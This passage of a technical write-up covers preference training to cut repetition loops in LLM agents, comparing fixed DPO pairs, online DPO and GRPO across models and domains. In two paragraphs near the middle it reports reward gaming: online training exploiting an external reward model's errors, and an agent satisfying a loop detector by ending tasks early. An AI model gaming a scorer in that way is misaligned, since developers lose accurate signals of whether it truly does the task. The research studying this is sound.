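Pairs can also come from a different model. After training on 2,331 pairs from Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B looped in 35.0% of runs, about the same as after training on 2,000 of its own pairs. Qwen3-14B looped in 9.3% of runs after training on Qwen3-8B's pairs, but its success rate stayed at about 44%, whereas training on its own pairs had raised it to 52.3%. A developer can therefore reuse one model's pairs to reduce loops in another, but may lose the gain in solved tasks.

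Outside agent work, the training did no visible harm. Qwen3-8B solved 53 of 182 programming problems before training on CodeGym pairs and 52 after, and it followed instructions about as well as it had.

### Fixed pairs and online training

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs. As the model changes, it reaches contexts that the pairs don't cover. Liquid AI saw other tokens begin to trigger loops after its first round of FTPO, and *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* mentions periodic retraining as new failures appear. Online methods reduce the problem by generating new outputs from the current model throughout training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics of preference training, suggests online DPO to address limited coverage in the preference data.

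In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same DPO loss but varied how often they updated the copy of the model that wrote the answers, which helps separate the effect of fresh data from that of the loss. They tested the models on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general instructions with those of a reference model.

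| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| DPO, all answers from the starting model | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, answering copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, answering copy updated at every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

With fresh answers, DPO did as well as GRPO or better, so the fixed data were the main handicap. On mathematics, an update every 100 steps was enough to close the gap. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) also found that a round of online DPO after ordinary DPO raised the win rate, even though the starting model had written all the original answers. Both results suggest collecting loops in several rounds rather than all at the start.

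These experiments tested new prompts that mostly resembled the training prompts. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and then had it summarise news articles. An AI judge preferred its summaries to human ones in 38% of cases after DPO and 59% after GRPO. When they trained it on news articles instead, with a larger model's summaries as the preferred ones, the figures rose to 79% and 80%. Data from the right domain made more difference than the choice of method. This suggests that preference pairs for reducing loops should come from every kind of task the model will face, which agrees with the failed transfer to CodeGym. They also found that training on the larger model's summaries made outputs less varied. A model that concentrates its probability on fewer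 continuations could become more prone to loops, but they didn't measure that.

Other comparisons also favour online methods or separate reward models over DPO on unfamiliar inputs. In *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025), GRPO generalised better than DPO to a new set of image prompts. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) found that a DPO-trained model's own probabilities ranked pairs of answers less accurately than a separately trained reward model did, both when the prompts changed and when a different model wrote the answers.

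*CroCo* (2026) is an exception. On Danish tasks, ordinary DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model's average by about 0.6 points, while online DPO changed it by at most 0.2 points. *CroCo* attributes this to online training exploiting the errors of an external reward model. A loop detector is also an external scorer, and a model can satisfy it by stopping early. The agent that *DeLoop* trained with GRPO and a loop penalty stopped early by calling `Done()` at 26.0% of the points where the untrained agent had looped, about as often as the DPO agent.

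Online training gave that GRPO agent no advantage over the DPO agent in avoiding loops. When the program dropped old steps instead of summarising them, a setting the GRPO agent had not seen in training, it looped in 24.7% of runs. The DPO agent looped in fewer than 13% of runs in every context setting. Two training runs can't overturn the general evidence, but they show that training on fixed preference pairs can reduce loops in a way that holds when the setting changes, at least within the same kind of task.

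### When training continues

Supervised fine-tuning after DPO can bring loops back, even when the new examples are good. In a smaller test, *DeLoop* found that Qwen3-8B looped in 6.5% of CodeGym runs after DPO. Fine-tuning it on successful runs then raised the rate to 29.7%, and another round of DPO lowered it to 2.3%. Something similar may have happened to the two Jais models that looped after Arabic training despite an earlier round of FTPO.

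In *Jais 3*, loops became even rarer after reinforcement learning followed FTPO. But this was a favourable test, because the rewards discouraged repetition and unfinished answers. In instruction following, repetitive answers lost up to 0.4 points, severely repetitive ones could score no higher than −0.5, and those that hit the token limit could score no higher than −0.25. In mathematics and code, answers that hit the limit scored 0. Whether FTPO's gains would last under rewards that ignore repetition remains untested.

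The safest order is to finish supervised fine-tuning before training against loops. If a later update adds more supervised examples, the developer should measure the loop rate again and keep the pair-collection program ready for another round.
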